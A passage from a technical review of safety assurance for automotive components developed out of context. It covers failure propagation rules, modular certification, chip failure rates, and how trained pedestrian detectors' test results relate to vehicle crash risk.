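which is twice the true speed. The decision routine divides 38.5 by 30, gets a time to collision of 1.28 seconds and requests braking. The true figure is 2.57 seconds. The car brakes hard for no good reason, although every distance reading was correct.

If the false speed of zero had occurred at a distance of 22 metres, when braking was already due, the routine would instead have omitted the request for one cycle. The routine therefore needs another rule, which maps a wrong input value to an omitted output.

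A tool analyses a larger system by applying the rules at every connection repeatedly until no new failures appear. If the supplier changes the estimator to divide by the time between the two measurements, it calculates the correct speed of 15 metres per second from 1.5 metres over 100 milliseconds. The estimator can keep its previous speed estimate while it waits for the late reading. Its rule becomes "late → normal", and the analyst can rerun the calculation without changing the other two rules.

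Integrators have to be pessimistic about components that come without such rules. *ArChes* (2021) presents a way to generate fault trees automatically from diagrams of control programs, using prepared rules for common building blocks. If a block is active when either of two inputs is active, its output is missing only if both inputs are missing, but one unwanted input is enough to produce an unwanted output. If a block has no rule, the analysis can only assume the worst case. A carmaker that bought an estimator without rules would likewise have to assume that any incoming fault could cause any outgoing failure, and might pay for protection it doesn't need.

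Gallina and Punnekkat object that FPTC considers few types of failure and doesn't support analysis of how a system mitigates them. They add failure types that database designers worry about, such as an operation that stops halfway.

Lisagor raises more basic problems with this family of methods. Rules that only combine failures can't distinguish a temporary effect from a lasting one. If a short circuit damages a generator, for example, the damage remains after the system has isolated the short circuit. Engineers also discover many interactions only while analysing failures. Lisagor thinks that asking separate teams to agree before the analysis on how their failure models will connect is like asking them to predict its results. An integrator should therefore expect to add connections that aren't in any supplier's model.

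### What a component guarantees when its neighbours fail

Aviation authorities certify an aircraft as a whole. When manufacturers began to run several functions on shared computers, they wanted to reuse safety arguments for individual programs. *Modular Certification* (Rushby, 2001, revised 2002) examines whether such reuse could work.

Rushby starts with a strong argument against modular certification, using Concorde's tyres. In normal operation, the tyres interact with the aircraft through its weight, the runway and the heat they give off after take-off. But a disintegrating tyre can also pierce the fuel tanks in the wings. No description of the normal interface would include this hazard, and another aircraft might not have it at all. The only way to find it is to examine the tyres on the particular aircraft. Rushby concludes that modular certification "in its most general form" is infeasible.

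He then considers a narrower case, in which several programs share a computing platform on a known aircraft. One program might control an engine and another its thrust reverser, which redirects the engine's thrust to slow the aircraft after landing. Engineers could certify each program using assumptions about the other. In an ordinary contract, they would assume that the other program works. For certification, they also have to show that nothing goes badly wrong if it fails, so their assumptions about the engine controller must cover how it behaves after it has failed.

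Rushby therefore proposes several levels of guarantee. Level 0 is normal operation, and higher numbers mean worse service. For the two programs, the levels might be:

| Level | Engine controller | Thrust reverser |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Controls the engine and sends fresh thrust data | Opens when the pilot requests it after landing |
| 1 | Keeps the engine at idle but sends no data | Stays closed and informs the pilot |
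| 2 | Shuts the engine down | Stays closed without informing the pilot |

Internal faults have severity levels too. If a component has internal faults at level 1, and all its neighbours deliver level 1 or better, the component must also deliver level 1 or better. The reverser may therefore drop to level 1 when the engine controller stops sending data. But the reverser's reduced service must not cause the engine controller to drop to level 2. Rushby calls this kind of escalation a "domino effect".

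Trying to make communication more reliable can allow one component's failure to stop another. Suppose an engine controller sends data to a thrust reverser and waits for an acknowledgement. If the reverser has failed, the engine controller waits forever. Rushby recommends that no component let another control its progress. The engine controller should write its data and carry on, and the reverser should check whether the data are fresh.

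The levels only work if a failed program can't, for example, overwrite other programs' memory or block their messages. The platform has to enforce these limits, because a failed program can't be relied on to respect them. With this protection, called partitioning, a faulty program can affect the others only by sending them wrong data or doing its own job badly.

Engineers must then show that each program performs its function safely and delivers one of its stated guarantees under every combination of faults in its fault model. This fault model also covers both the expected failures of neighbours, which Rushby calls the external fault hypothesis, and the kinds, numbers and rates of failures inside the component, which he calls the internal fault hypothesis.

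Each program's argument relies on the other's, and such circular reasoning can be unsound. Rushby points to a rule by McMillan that avoids the problem and that he had verified with a theorem prover. The rule covers only one assumption and one guarantee per component, and he left extending it to several levels for future work.

He also claims less than an SEooC supplier might wish, because engineers still certify every program for a particular aircraft. But the levels are useful to such a supplier, because a safety manual that includes only level 0 doesn't show the integrator what remains after a failure.

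### One chip, two failure rates

Chip makers express failure rates in FIT, or failures per billion hours of operation. An imaginary steering microcontroller might have a rate of 100 FIT. Its maker assumes an external watchdog, a timer that switches the motor off if the chip stops sending regular signals. Diagnostic coverage is the proportion of the failure rate that such mechanisms detect or control.

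| | With the watchdog | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| All failures | 100 FIT | 100 FIT |
| Diagnostic coverage | 97% | 60% |
| Undetected failures | 3 FIT | 40 FIT |

For simplicity, this example assumes that every undetected failure is dangerous. The carmaker must divide its hardware target for the ASIL D steering function among all the parts involved, and has allowed 5 FIT for this chip. The chip is within that allowance with the watchdog, but reaches eight times the allowance without it. A million cars, each driven 400 hours a year, would have about one undetected failure a year with the watchdog and 16 without it.

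In the safety manual, the watchdog should appear in the same sentence as the "3 FIT" figure. If they are in different chapters, a hurried buyer may copy the figure and leave out the circuit.

The watchdog can also fail without anyone noticing. Microchip calls this a latent fault, meaning a hidden fault that is not unsafe in itself but may prevent the detection of a later one. Suppose the watchdogs in a fleet are out of action for 10% of the operating time. The average rate of undetected chip failures is then

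$$0.9 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 40 = 6.7 \text{ FIT},$$

which is over the allowance again. The manual should therefore also require a test of the watchdog, perhaps each time the car starts.

ISO 26262 requires more than keeping within a failure-rate allowance. *Quantification of Plausibility Cross-checks in Safety Related Control System Architecture Design* (Williams, 2019) also uses a single-point fault metric and a latent fault metric. These measure how well the design covers faults, so a chip with a low failure rate can still have too little coverage.

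Even the original 100 FIT depends on how the customer uses the chip, so a figure calculated for a cool cabin doesn't apply beside a hot engine. Texas Instruments (2022) provides a spreadsheet that lets customers adjust the failure rate estimate for one of its automotive chips to account for geographical location, life cycle, cooling and power.

### Faults without an entry or a rate

A fault model covers only the faults that somebody thought of. Eclipse S-CORE asks engineers to extend its list when they need more entries, but they first have to notice that one is missing. In his later slides, *Compositional Assurance*, Rushby asks for assurance that engineers have overlooked no interface, including interaction through the physical system that the software controls. The speed control and stability control described earlier interact in this way on a slippery road, because both act on the same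 wheels even when partitioning keeps their programs apart inside the computer.

A list of faults and failure classes describes a trained detector's failures poorly, because the detector may miss a pedestrian even when nothing has broken, and may do so in several consecutive images.

A supplier can list design faults but can't give them a meaningful rate. The motor driver might contain a mistake that reverses the torque at one rare combination of speed and temperature. The supplier would correct the mistake if it knew about it, and otherwise has no basis for estimating how often the combination occurs. Entering a rate of zero would be wrong, and adding a guess to the chip's 3 FIT would make the total look measured when part of it is opinion.

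The supplier can still list "torque reversed" as a possible outgoing failure and leave the rate blank. The carmaker should then assume the failure will happen and check whether the monitoring circuit cuts the power in time. This protects the car against undiscovered design faults, as long as they produce a listed failure and the monitoring circuit doesn't have the same fault.

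## What changes when the component is a trained model?

The supplier of a motor driver can specify what its software must do, test it against that specification and list the ways it might fail. The supplier of a pedestrian detector must give the integrator the same information about assumptions, assessed properties and failures, but all of it is harder to produce because no document contains the rule the detector uses to identify pedestrians. To build the detector, engineers collect images in which people have marked the pedestrians, and a training program adjusts millions of numbers in a neural network until its output mostly matches the marks.

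### A function without a full specification

*Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) points out that if engineers could completely specify the task, they might not need machine learning. ISO 26262 implicitly assumes that somebody has specified every function. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) reports that without a complete specification, nobody can fully verify a perception system, and tests of it are generally incomplete.

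A supplier can still specify parts of the task. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, shows how much the requirement "detect a pedestrian in the road" leaves open. Someone must decide which characteristics make a pedestrian, from what distance the detector must find one, how much of the body a parked car may hide, and how many images in a row the detector may get wrong before the vehicle acts unsafely. The number of images depends on the vehicle.

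The University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of such a refinement. When a car is 50 metres from a crossing, it must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct positions. For the trained model, this becomes a requirement that no rectangle it draws around a pedestrian is more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest one that contains the whole pedestrian. An engineer can test this on labelled images. But a detector that draws no rectangles would pass, so the supplier needs a second requirement that limits missed pedestrians.

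Burton writes the contract for a trained model as

$$\forall i \in I:\quad A(i) \Rightarrow G(i, M(i)),$$

where $I$ is the set of possible inputs, $M(i)$ the output for input $i$, and $A$ and $G$ the assumption and guarantee. The supplier of the braking decision routine could derive its guarantee by adding up delays. Nobody can do this for every image a camera might take, so Burton replaces the strict condition with a probability:

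$$P(G \mid A) \geq AC.$$

$AC$ is the lowest acceptable probability that the model meets its guarantee when the assumption holds. One missed pedestrian therefore no longer proves that the supplier broke the contract. The probability also depends on how often each kind of input occurs, and nobody can describe that exactly for real roads.

### The assumption that use resembles testing

Suppose a detector misses pedestrians in 2% of daylight images and 10% of night images. On a test set with 90% daylight images, it misses 2.8%. For a carmaker whose customers do half their driving at night, the same detector misses 6%. The published 2.8% was correct for the test set's mix of day and night images, which the supplier may never have written down.

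Every figure measured on test images depends on the assumption that images in use will resemble the test images in whatever ways affect the detector. The supplier can't fully list those ways because nobody wrote the detector's rule. The following conditions are especially easy to leave out.

| Condition | What the supplier took for granted | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and mounting | The test car's camera, lens, height and angle | People look smaller, or the detector misjudges their distance |
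| Image processing | The brightness, sharpening and compression of the test images | A new setting removes detail in dark areas |
| Labelling rules | The annotators skipped people less than 40 pixels tall | Misses of distant people never counted as errors |
| Mix of conditions | 90% of the test images show daylight | The average miss rate is too low for a night-time fleet |
| Software version | The tested network and the programs around it | An update changes the results without any visible sign |
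| Output threshold | The detector reports only objects that score above 0.5 | A higher threshold removes ghosts but also real pedestrians |

The mounting can matter more than a buyer would guess. Some detectors estimate distance from the point where a person's feet appear in the image. For a level camera at height $h$, with a focal length of $f$ pixels, feet that appear $y$ pixels below the horizon are at a distance of

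$$d = \frac{f\,h}{y}.$$

With $f = 1{,}000$ and $h = 1.4$ metres, the feet of a person 40 metres away appear 35 pixels below the horizon. Hard braking can tilt a car forward by about one degree. If the camera points one degree further down than the software assumes, the feet appear about 17.5 pixels higher in the image, and the estimated distance doubles to 80 metres.

The AMLAS guidance gives the example of a cancer-screening model that may receive X-ray images from several types of device, or from devices of one type that are configured differently. The model's performance may vary between them, so the developers have to define which devices and configurations are allowed.

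Stating only the network's version number is also not enough, because the camera's software may come from another company, and an update to its noise reduction changes every image the detector receives. Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems’ Perception Capabilities*, warn that over-the-air updates can change a vehicle's behaviour overnight, which makes it even harder for a driver to predict its mistakes.

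### Harm with nothing broken

Most of a detector's harmful outputs come from performance insufficiencies, such as trouble detecting people in dark clothing, so an engineer who looks for a defect will find none. Molloy and McDermid observe that cameras now rarely fail completely, and that the available data more often show a good image being misinterpreted.

Burton adapts the chain from fault to error to failure for such cases. A gap in the training data leaves the model with an insufficiency. The model produces an error only when a particular input, called a triggering condition, exposes that insufficiency. Another program may still catch the error, for example by comparing the output with a radar reading. If none does, the vehicle may act unsafely. UL Solutions, a testing and certification company, gives the example of training images that lack a certain kind of animal. The triggering condition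 is that animal standing on the road.

Unlike a chip's random failures, which have a rate per hour of operation, an insufficiency in a trained model has no rate of its own, because the harm depends on how often the trigger occurs. For example, a detector that misses moose carries a very different risk in Norway than in Spain.

The computer that runs the model can still have ordinary faults, which Burton leaves to ISO 26262 and IEC 61508. A detector's fault model therefore has to cover both hardware faults, such as a flipped memory bit, and model errors, such as failing to detect a moose.

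### A failure model for an object detector

The failure classes used for conventional components, such as omission and commission, also apply to a detector, but they need to be reinterpreted. Molloy and McDermid start from HAZOP, a method the chemical industry developed for analysing flows through pipes. Analysts apply guidewords such as "more", "less" and "late" to each flow to work out what could go wrong. Molloy and McDermid reinterpret these guidewords for a perception system's description of its surroundings. For instance, "as well as" means that the system reports an object that isn't there. They also add "intermittent", for objects that the system reports in some images but not in others.

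They admit that several of their ten guidewords overlap. A supplier could use this shorter list, which adds long runs of errors and misleading confidence scores, two kinds of failure that Burton's requirements address.

| Failure | Example | Possible effect on emergency braking |
|---|---|---|
| Missed object | No report of a pedestrian half hidden by a tree | The car doesn't brake |
| Ghost object | A pedestrian reported where there is only a reflection | The car brakes on an open road |
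| Misclassified object | A pedestrian reported as street furniture | The software expects the person to stay still |
| Misplaced object | A pedestrian at 20 metres reported at 30 | The car brakes late |
| Late object | The first report comes 0.8 seconds before a collision | Braking only reduces the impact |
| Flickering object | A cyclist present in every second image | The routine never gets enough matching reports in a row |
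| Persistent error | A pedestrian missed in every image while in shadow | Waiting for more images doesn't help |
| Wrong confidence | Reports scored 0.9 are right only 60% of the time | The routine trusts reports that it should check |

Molloy and McDermid show two perception errors that happened on the road. One Tesla displayed a cloud formation as a crossing truck, and another misidentified the moon as an amber traffic light. They think the first error was unlikely to be hazardous, since the false truck would disappear as the car drove on. The second error could have caused a rear-end collision if the car had slowed in traffic.

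The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 shows how failures combine with the design of the vehicle. An Uber test car hit her as she crossed the road. According to Molloy and McDermid, the system identified her only 1.2 seconds before impact and had repeatedly changed its classification of her in the preceding seconds. The software discarded an object's movement history whenever it reclassified the object, so at one point it predicted that she would travel along the left-turn lanes and not across the road. The same changes in classification would have affected a planner that kept the history much less, but a detector's supplier can't tell which kind of planner a customer has.

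An average miss rate does not distinguish scattered errors from persistent ones. Suppose a detector takes 20 images per second and misses a pedestrian in 5 out of 100. If the misses are scattered, each one loses a twentieth of a second. If all five come in a row, a car at 15 metres per second covers 3.75 metres without a report. Successive images show the same pedestrian in the same coat and light, so runs of misses are far more likely than if the misses were independent. A supplier should therefore report the length of runs as well as the rate.

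Burton requires that about 80% of the objects the model reports with a confidence score of 0.8 be real and correctly identified. Molloy and McDermid add that trained models are often overconfident about inputs that were rare in training, the inputs where a low score would be most useful. Even perfectly accurate scores apply only to objects the model reports, so a pedestrian it misses has no score.

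Even impossible values, such as a negative distance, are harmless only if the receiver rejects them. Molloy and McDermid mention a medical device that caused two deaths at least partly because it didn't respond to impossible values.

Molloy and McDermid expect engineers to finish the hazard analysis of the whole vehicle before applying the guidewords to specific driving scenarios. A supplier assessing a component out of context has to invent those scenarios and should publish them with the list.

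### How an output leads to a hazard

Smith and colleagues sort a model's outputs by how they contribute to a hazard, and call the categories hazard contribution modes. These differ from failure modes, which describe how a component fails, whether or not anybody could get hurt. A hazard contribution mode always involves a hazard, even if the component did exactly what its developers wanted.

Three limits on error separate the cases: the largest error that still counts as accurate, the largest the requirements allow, and the largest the vehicle can tolerate before it becomes unsafe. Suppose a detector's distance estimate counts as accurate within 1 metre of the true distance, and its requirement allows an error of 3 metres. If the car becomes unsafe at an error of 2 metres, an error of 2.5 metres meets the requirement but is hazardous. In a car that becomes unsafe at 0.8 metres, even an estimate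 that is off by 0.9 metres, and so counts as accurate, is hazardous.

The other distinction is between expected and unexpected performance. An output is expected if it matches what developers saw when they validated the model. Together, the two distinctions give four modes. The first three examples below come from Smith and colleagues.

| Mode | Example | Typical cause |
|---|---|---|
| Expected and accurate | A lane-keeping model correctly locates lane markings that road workers have replaced | The training data left out a known hazardous condition |
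| Expected with error | Sensor errors make a lane boundary seem farther away than it is, and the car leaves its lane | Developers didn't relate the model's error to the vehicle's safety limit |
| Unexpected and accurate | A drone avoids a head-on collision by banking left, which training rewarded, but the rules of the air require both aircraft to bank right | The situation differs from those in training |
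| Unexpected with error | A detector reports a new type of delivery robot as a distant adult | Nothing like it appeared in training or validation |

The example of the old lane markings is a good reason to use these categories alongside an ordinary failure analysis. If the labelling rules required annotators to mark every painted line, the supplier's test would score the model's answer as correct, and the error would not appear in any miss rate.

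Smith and colleagues expect developers to manage the expected modes largely by prevention, for example with better data. For the unexpected modes, they rely more on the rest of the system to detect trouble during operation and recover from it, which leaves much of the work to the integrator.

### A boundary statement for an invented detector

The following statement shows what a supplier could hand over for a pedestrian detector. The product and all its figures are invented.

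The component is version 3.2 of a pedestrian detector. A checksum covers the network and the programs that prepare its images and filter its output. For each pedestrian it detects, the detector returns a rectangle, a distance, a score from 0 to 1 and the time of the image. The supplier assumed the detector would be used for emergency braking in passenger cars at up to 50 kilometres per hour.

**Assumptions of use**

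1. The camera and lens are the named models, and the camera takes 20 images per second.
2. The lens is 1.3 to 1.5 metres above the road. The integrator supplies its height to within 2 centimetres and, for every image, its tilt to within 0.1 degrees.
3. The camera uses the supplied image-processing settings, without cropping or compression.
4. The car uses the detector only in daylight or on lit streets, in dry weather or light rain.
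5. The output threshold stays at 0.5.
6. The detector runs on the named processor with its full share of time and memory.
7. The braking function doesn't treat an empty list as proof that the road is clear.

**Assessed properties.** The supplier filmed 3,000 encounters with pedestrians and used none of them for training. The pedestrians were over 1 metre tall, 5 to 40 metres away and at least half visible.

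| Property | Daylight (2,000 encounters) | Lit streets at night (1,000 encounters) |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians missed, per image | 3% | 8% |
| Encounters with at least five misses in a row | 12 | 31 |
| Distances within 10% of the true value | 96% | 91% |
| Correct reports among those scored 0.75 to 0.85 | 79% | 64% |
| Ghosts lasting three images or more | 1 in 40 hours | 1 in 15 hours |
| Longest delay from image to output | 90 milliseconds | 90 milliseconds |

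**Known failure modes**

- *Missed, sometimes persistently:* people in dark clothing, people lying down, people behind umbrellas.
- *Ghost:* life-size posters and reflections in shop windows.
- *Misclassified:* wheelchair users, whom the detector may report as "other object".
- *Misplaced:* people on steps or steep slopes, because the distance estimate assumes a flat road.
- *Late:* people who step out from behind a vehicle, whom the detector reports after three images.
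- *Flickering:* people in groups, who hide one another.
- *Wrong confidence:* scores at night are too high.
- *Computer faults:* the output stops, or repeats with an old time. A counter in each message exposes both.

**Not assessed.** Children under 1 metre tall, fog, snow, unlit roads, dirt on the windscreen and deliberate attempts to deceive the detector.

A van maker with a camera 2.1 metres above the road would stop at assumption 2, because its van does not meet it. A carmaker whose cars are often driven at night can weight the two columns by its own share of night driving, which it could not do with a single average. Whether 12 long runs of misses in 2,000 encounters are tolerable depends on the car's speed, its brakes and its other sensors.

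If all the filming took place in summer, the supplier has tested few people in thick winter coats, and a carmaker in Finland would not learn this from any of the seven assumptions.

### Requirements from a real system and from an assumed one

AMLAS assesses a component as part of its system, unlike an out-of-context assessment. Hawkins and colleagues treat safety as meaningful only within the wider context of the system and its surroundings. Before starting, developers need safety requirements from the analysis of the whole system, along with descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the component's role. The six stages are scoping, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment, and each ends with a piece of safety argument in Goal Structuring Notation.

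In the scoping stage, engineers allocate some of the system's requirements to the trained component, taking into account other components that could catch its errors and people who might step in. For example, a cancer-screening model has less to achieve alone if a clinician independently checks each result. The operating environment can matter just as much. A model that predicts deaths among intensive-care patients with COVID-19 is highly sensitive to each hospital's admission criteria, which change with the number of free beds.

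The top claim of the resulting argument is that the component satisfies its allocated requirements in the defined environment. The argument explicitly assumes, in A1.1, that those requirements are correct, which the safety case for the whole system must prove. An out-of-context supplier can follow all the later stages and write the same claim, but no system safety case then supports A1.1. The supplier has guessed the failure conditions that link the model to a hazard, the acceptable level of risk, and the help the model gets from other parts of the system. The integrator must later support A1.1 or show that the guesses were good enough.

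Wrong assumptions are harder to correct in a trained model than in ordinary software, because the requirements determine which data the developers collect. Suppose a supplier assumed that detecting people up to 50 metres away was enough, and told its annotators to ignore anyone beyond 60, but a customer with faster cars needs 80. Instead of changing a constant in the code, the supplier has to label the distant people, perhaps film more of them, retrain the model and repeat every test, since retraining may also have changed its results at close range.

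In *Safety of Perception Systems for Automated Driving*, Kochanthara, Singh and colleagues (2023) assessed the perception system of Apollo, an open-source driving system, for a specific use: driving on a Dutch highway. They identified 58 safety requirements for this use and checked the system's design against them. The design fulfilled 38, including all the requirements on conventional software, but left most of those specific to machine learning unfulfilled. A design-level check can't show how well the software works on the road, so even the 38 need further evidence. The results suggest that developers who know how to design safe conventional software may still neglect the trained parts.

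### What the standards provide

ISO 21448 fits trained models better than ISO 26262 does, because it covers harm that occurs without a malfunction. According to Burton, it requires quantitative acceptance criteria and related validation targets for each safety goal, which engineers can pass down to a perception system. The standard's short clause on elements out of context lets a supplier work from an assumed vehicle, but the supplier must then assume these numbers too. Hoss and colleagues examined the standard's 2019 forerunner and found that its list of things to consider when testing perception was incomplete and did not specify the actual tests. They tentatively suggest that the out-of-context procedure in ISO 26262 might show how to organise development of a perception system while the rest of the driving function is unknown.

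The most specific document for cars is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It adapts or extends ISO 26262 for malfunctions of AI systems and ISO 21448 for their insufficiencies. According to its introduction, uses of AI vary too widely and the technology changes too quickly for detailed requirements on products or processes, so the document focuses on principles for building an assurance argument for each project.

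Hazard and risk analysis is outside the document's scope and remains with the engineers of the whole vehicle. One clause covers the interaction with their work, but no clause heading mentions an element out of context. A supplier who wants to use the document without a customer therefore has to borrow the procedure from ISO 26262 or ISO 21448 and make assumptions in place of the missing vehicle analysis. The annexes of ISO's final draft help somewhat by including an example of how to argue that an assumption deserves confidence.

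ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full International Standard. ISO published it in December 2024 and already lists it as due for revision, so a supplier should state which edition it used.

Outside the car industry, the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) addresses functional safety and AI. According to ANSI's listing, its scope covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI, and AI used to develop safety functions. The distinction is useful to a component supplier because a conventional safety function can greatly reduce what must be shown about the model. The report also groups AI technologies by how far existing standards can be applied to them. ISO/PAS 8800 treats ISO 26262 as sufficient for the simplest class.

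A technical report gives information but sets no requirements. ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to set them, and is planned in three parts covering requirements, guidance and examples. The first part, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*, entered the work programme in May 2024. According to BSI, the British standards body, the series keeps the scope of the earlier work and includes details specific to machine learning. None of these scope statements mentions components developed apart from a system.

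### Components graded as not safety-relevant

If the assumed hazard analysis gives a supplier's detector no ASIL, ISO 26262 marks it "QM", for quality management, meaning that ordinary good development practice is enough. The supplier might then expect to avoid most of this work. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at Qualcomm, which makes chips for cars, argue that a trained component with this grade can still cause hazards.

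The paper's example is a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. A perception component determines whether the car is on a suitable road. Suppose the car is on an ordinary road beside a motorway and the component wrongly locates it on the motorway. The car offers the feature, the driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits another vehicle.

In Abbaspour and colleagues' analysis under ISO 26262, the possible injuries are severe (S2), the situation has a low probability (E2), and drivers can normally control it (C2). This combination gives QM, so the scenario needs no ASIL measures. They also note that the driver is responsible for activating the feature only where it is safe. As they apply ISO 21448, the same scenario needs further work, because any severity and controllability above zero call for an assessment of the remaining risk.

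The grade is also sensitive to how likely the situation is. If the situation had a medium probability (E3), the grade would be ASIL A. E3 could be the right rating in a country where many ordinary roads run beside motorways, and a supplier who doesn't know where the cars will drive can't rule it out.

The example proves less than the paper's title suggests. Abbaspour and colleagues assume, for the sake of discussion, that the remaining risk is above the acceptable level, and they report no measurements of how often the error occurs. One of their sample requirements demands at least 99% correct classifications and no more than one false classification in ten hours. Another has the component calculate its confidence at least five times per second, or at least 180,000 times in ten hours. If each result counts as a classification, the 99% limit would allow at least 1,800 false ones, so the limit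 of one false classification makes it redundant.

Their main point holds despite these objections, because a QM grade comes from an analysis of malfunctions, and the component in the example does not malfunction. The grade also relies on a driver who knows where the feature is safe to use, but the car has just wrongly indicated to that driver that the road is suitable. A supplier who labels a detector "QM" should state that the label covers malfunctions only, name the assumed role of the driver, and list the detector's insufficiencies as fully as it would for an ASIL D component.

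## How is a bought model's measured performance tied to the safety of the vehicle?

The supplier of a pedestrian detector usually reports an average, such as the share of pedestrians it finds per image, but the integrator needs to know how often the detector's errors will make the car hit somebody. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this gap with two sample claims from an earlier safety case template. One is that a vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles, and the other is that an object detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template doesn't explain how the 87% affects the crash rate.

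### The same average with very different risks

Suppose a detector misses 5% of pedestrians in each frame, meaning each image from the camera. The braking function has ten frames in which to notice a pedestrian, and a single detection is enough to stop the car in time. If every miss is independent of the others, the chance of missing a pedestrian in all ten frames is

$$0.05^{10} \approx 10^{-13},$$

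or about 1 in 10 trillion.

Suppose the detector misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 in every frame, perhaps because of a dark coat against a dark hedge, and misses each of the other 999 in 4.9% of frames, independently. The average miss rate is still 5%, but the chance of ten misses in a row is about 1 in 1,000. That is ten billion times as high as it would be if the detector missed every pedestrian in 5% of frames, independently.

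Real detectors are probably more like this one than the one with independent misses. The average can also improve without making the car safer. If the supplier halved the ordinary miss rate from 4.9% to 2.45%, its published average would look almost twice as good, but the car would hit just as many people.

### From a crash rate to a test result

To connect a component's test results to the vehicle's safety argument, Salay and colleagues developed a template called the Integration Safety Case for Perception, or ISCaP. Its top claim limits the probability that a randomly chosen moment of driving is a crash caused by a perception error. Engineers break this claim down in four steps:

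1. They list the patterns of perception error that could cause each hazard in the vehicle's hazard analysis. For example, a car waiting to turn left might miss an oncoming car for several frames. They also reserve part of the permitted risk for patterns that nobody has listed.
2. For each pattern, they estimate how often the dangerous situation arises, how likely the component is to produce the pattern in that situation, and how likely a crash then is. They also have to show that perception errors can't cause this crash without the pattern.
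3. They divide the error probability by conditions that affect perception but not the car's movement, such as glare or crowds.
4. They relate the probability of the whole pattern to the probability of an error in one frame, which the supplier can measure.

For one pattern, the second step gives

$$P(\text{crash}) = P(\text{situation}) \times P(\text{pattern} \mid \text{situation}) \times P(\text{crash} \mid \text{pattern, situation}).$$

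The single-frame tests count only errors that belong to a hazardous pattern. For example, missing a car two streets away would lower an ordinary accuracy score but would not affect the results of these tests.

For unlisted patterns, Salay and colleagues suggest starting from an American catalogue of pre-crash scenarios that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, which leaves 0.6% uncovered. They acknowledge that this assumes data about human drivers applies to automated ones. This assumption seems doubtful, since an automated car may crash in situations that people handle easily.

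Their case study applies the template to PointPillars, a detector that finds objects in scans from a laser scanner. A car travelling at 40 kilometres per hour approaches a stopped car and receives ten frames per second. The team used physics and simulation to find that interrupting the braking for 0.48 seconds, or five frames, could cause a collision in the worst case. A tracker, software that follows objects from frame to frame, loses the stopped car only after nine consecutive misses. The detector must therefore miss the car at least 14 times, nine for the tracker to lose it and five more to interrupt the braking for long enough to risk a collision. The approach lasts at most 55 frames, so the hazardous pattern is 14 or more misses in 55 frames.

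The team measured the miss rate on frames from KITTI, a public collection of recordings made around Karlsruhe in clear summer daylight.

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit used, at 99% confidence | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Chance of at least 14 misses in 55 frames | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 490 |

The limit is about one hazardous pattern in 10,000 approaches, weighted by how often each kind of scene occurs. The team assumed that a stopped car waits at every intersection, that intersections are 500 metres apart, and that every hazardous pattern ends in a crash. The resulting limit is $2.2 \times 10^{-7}$ crashes per frame.

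At ten frames per second, that allows one crash in about 125 hours, or every 5,000 kilometres, which no carmaker could accept. The limit is deliberately pessimistic, however. Crowded scenes account for 89% of the total, although the detector's measured miss rate was slightly lower in them. Their limit is high because the team had only 67 such frames. If more crowd data brought that limit down from 11.0% to 6.7%, the total would fall by a factor of more than eight without any change to the detector.

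The calculation also assumes that misses are independent. Salay and colleagues consider this appropriate for typical cars but not for unusual ones, where a miss in one frame probably means misses in all the following frames. If the detector persistently missed 1 stopped car in 1,000, those cars alone would produce ten times as many hazardous patterns as the calculated limit allows. The tests scored frames individually, so they could not reveal such cars.

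The template is still useful to a buyer because its structure depends on the perception task, not on the particular detector. Retraining the detector therefore changes only the test results at the bottom and the numbers calculated from them. An integrator can also use the template to work backwards from an acceptable crash rate to the miss rate to demand from suppliers.

### Working back from the brakes

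An integrator using ISCaP has to find out which error sequences are dangerous. MoSAFE (Model-based SOTIF Analysis of Failures and Errors) is a 2024 method for doing this. Engineers start from a harmful vehicle behaviour, such as interrupted braking, and trace it back through the software to the detector.

In the method's main example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second should brake gently and stop 5 metres behind a stopped vehicle. Engineers build a simple model of the car's movement, insert interruptions in the braking, and calculate the shortest total interruption that could lead to each severity of crash.

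| Total braking interruption | Worst possible impact speed | ISO 26262 severity |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1.97 seconds | No impact | None |
| 1.97 to 2.29 seconds | 5.3 metres per second | S0 |
| 2.29 to 2.76 seconds | 7.8 metres per second | S1 |
| 2.76 to 3.57 seconds | 10.3 metres per second | S2 |
| More than 3.57 seconds | 15 metres per second | S3 |

These limits depend only on the total length of the interruptions, because several short ones are never worse than a single one of that length at the worst moment.

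Next, the engineers work back through the software. The planner stops braking whenever the tracker reports a clear road. A collision therefore requires the tracker to lose the vehicle for at least 19 steps of a tenth of a second each. The tracker can bridge short gaps in the detections but never adds misses of its own, so the detector must also have missed the vehicle at least 19 times. The whole approach normally takes 150 frames, and fewer than 19 misses in those frames can't cause this collision.

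The method's developers checked a similar calculation against a real automated driving system running in a detailed simulator. Their model predicted that 16 consecutive misses would be safe. They simulated 100 approaches for each gap length from 23 to 27 missed frames, with the gap at the worst moment. None of the approaches with 23 misses ended in a collision, but 17 of those with 24 misses did, as did all 100 with 27. The predicted limit was lower mainly because the model assumed that the car would accelerate as hard as possible during the gap. The 500 simulations took 7.5 hours on one desktop computer.

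From these results, the developers propose limiting the probability of 24 or more misses within the 56 frames of the approach. That threshold is rather bold, because 100 runs without a collision at 23 misses show only that the collision rate is below about 3%, at 95% confidence. Until someone runs more simulations, an integrator would do better to treat 17 misses as potentially dangerous, in line with the model.

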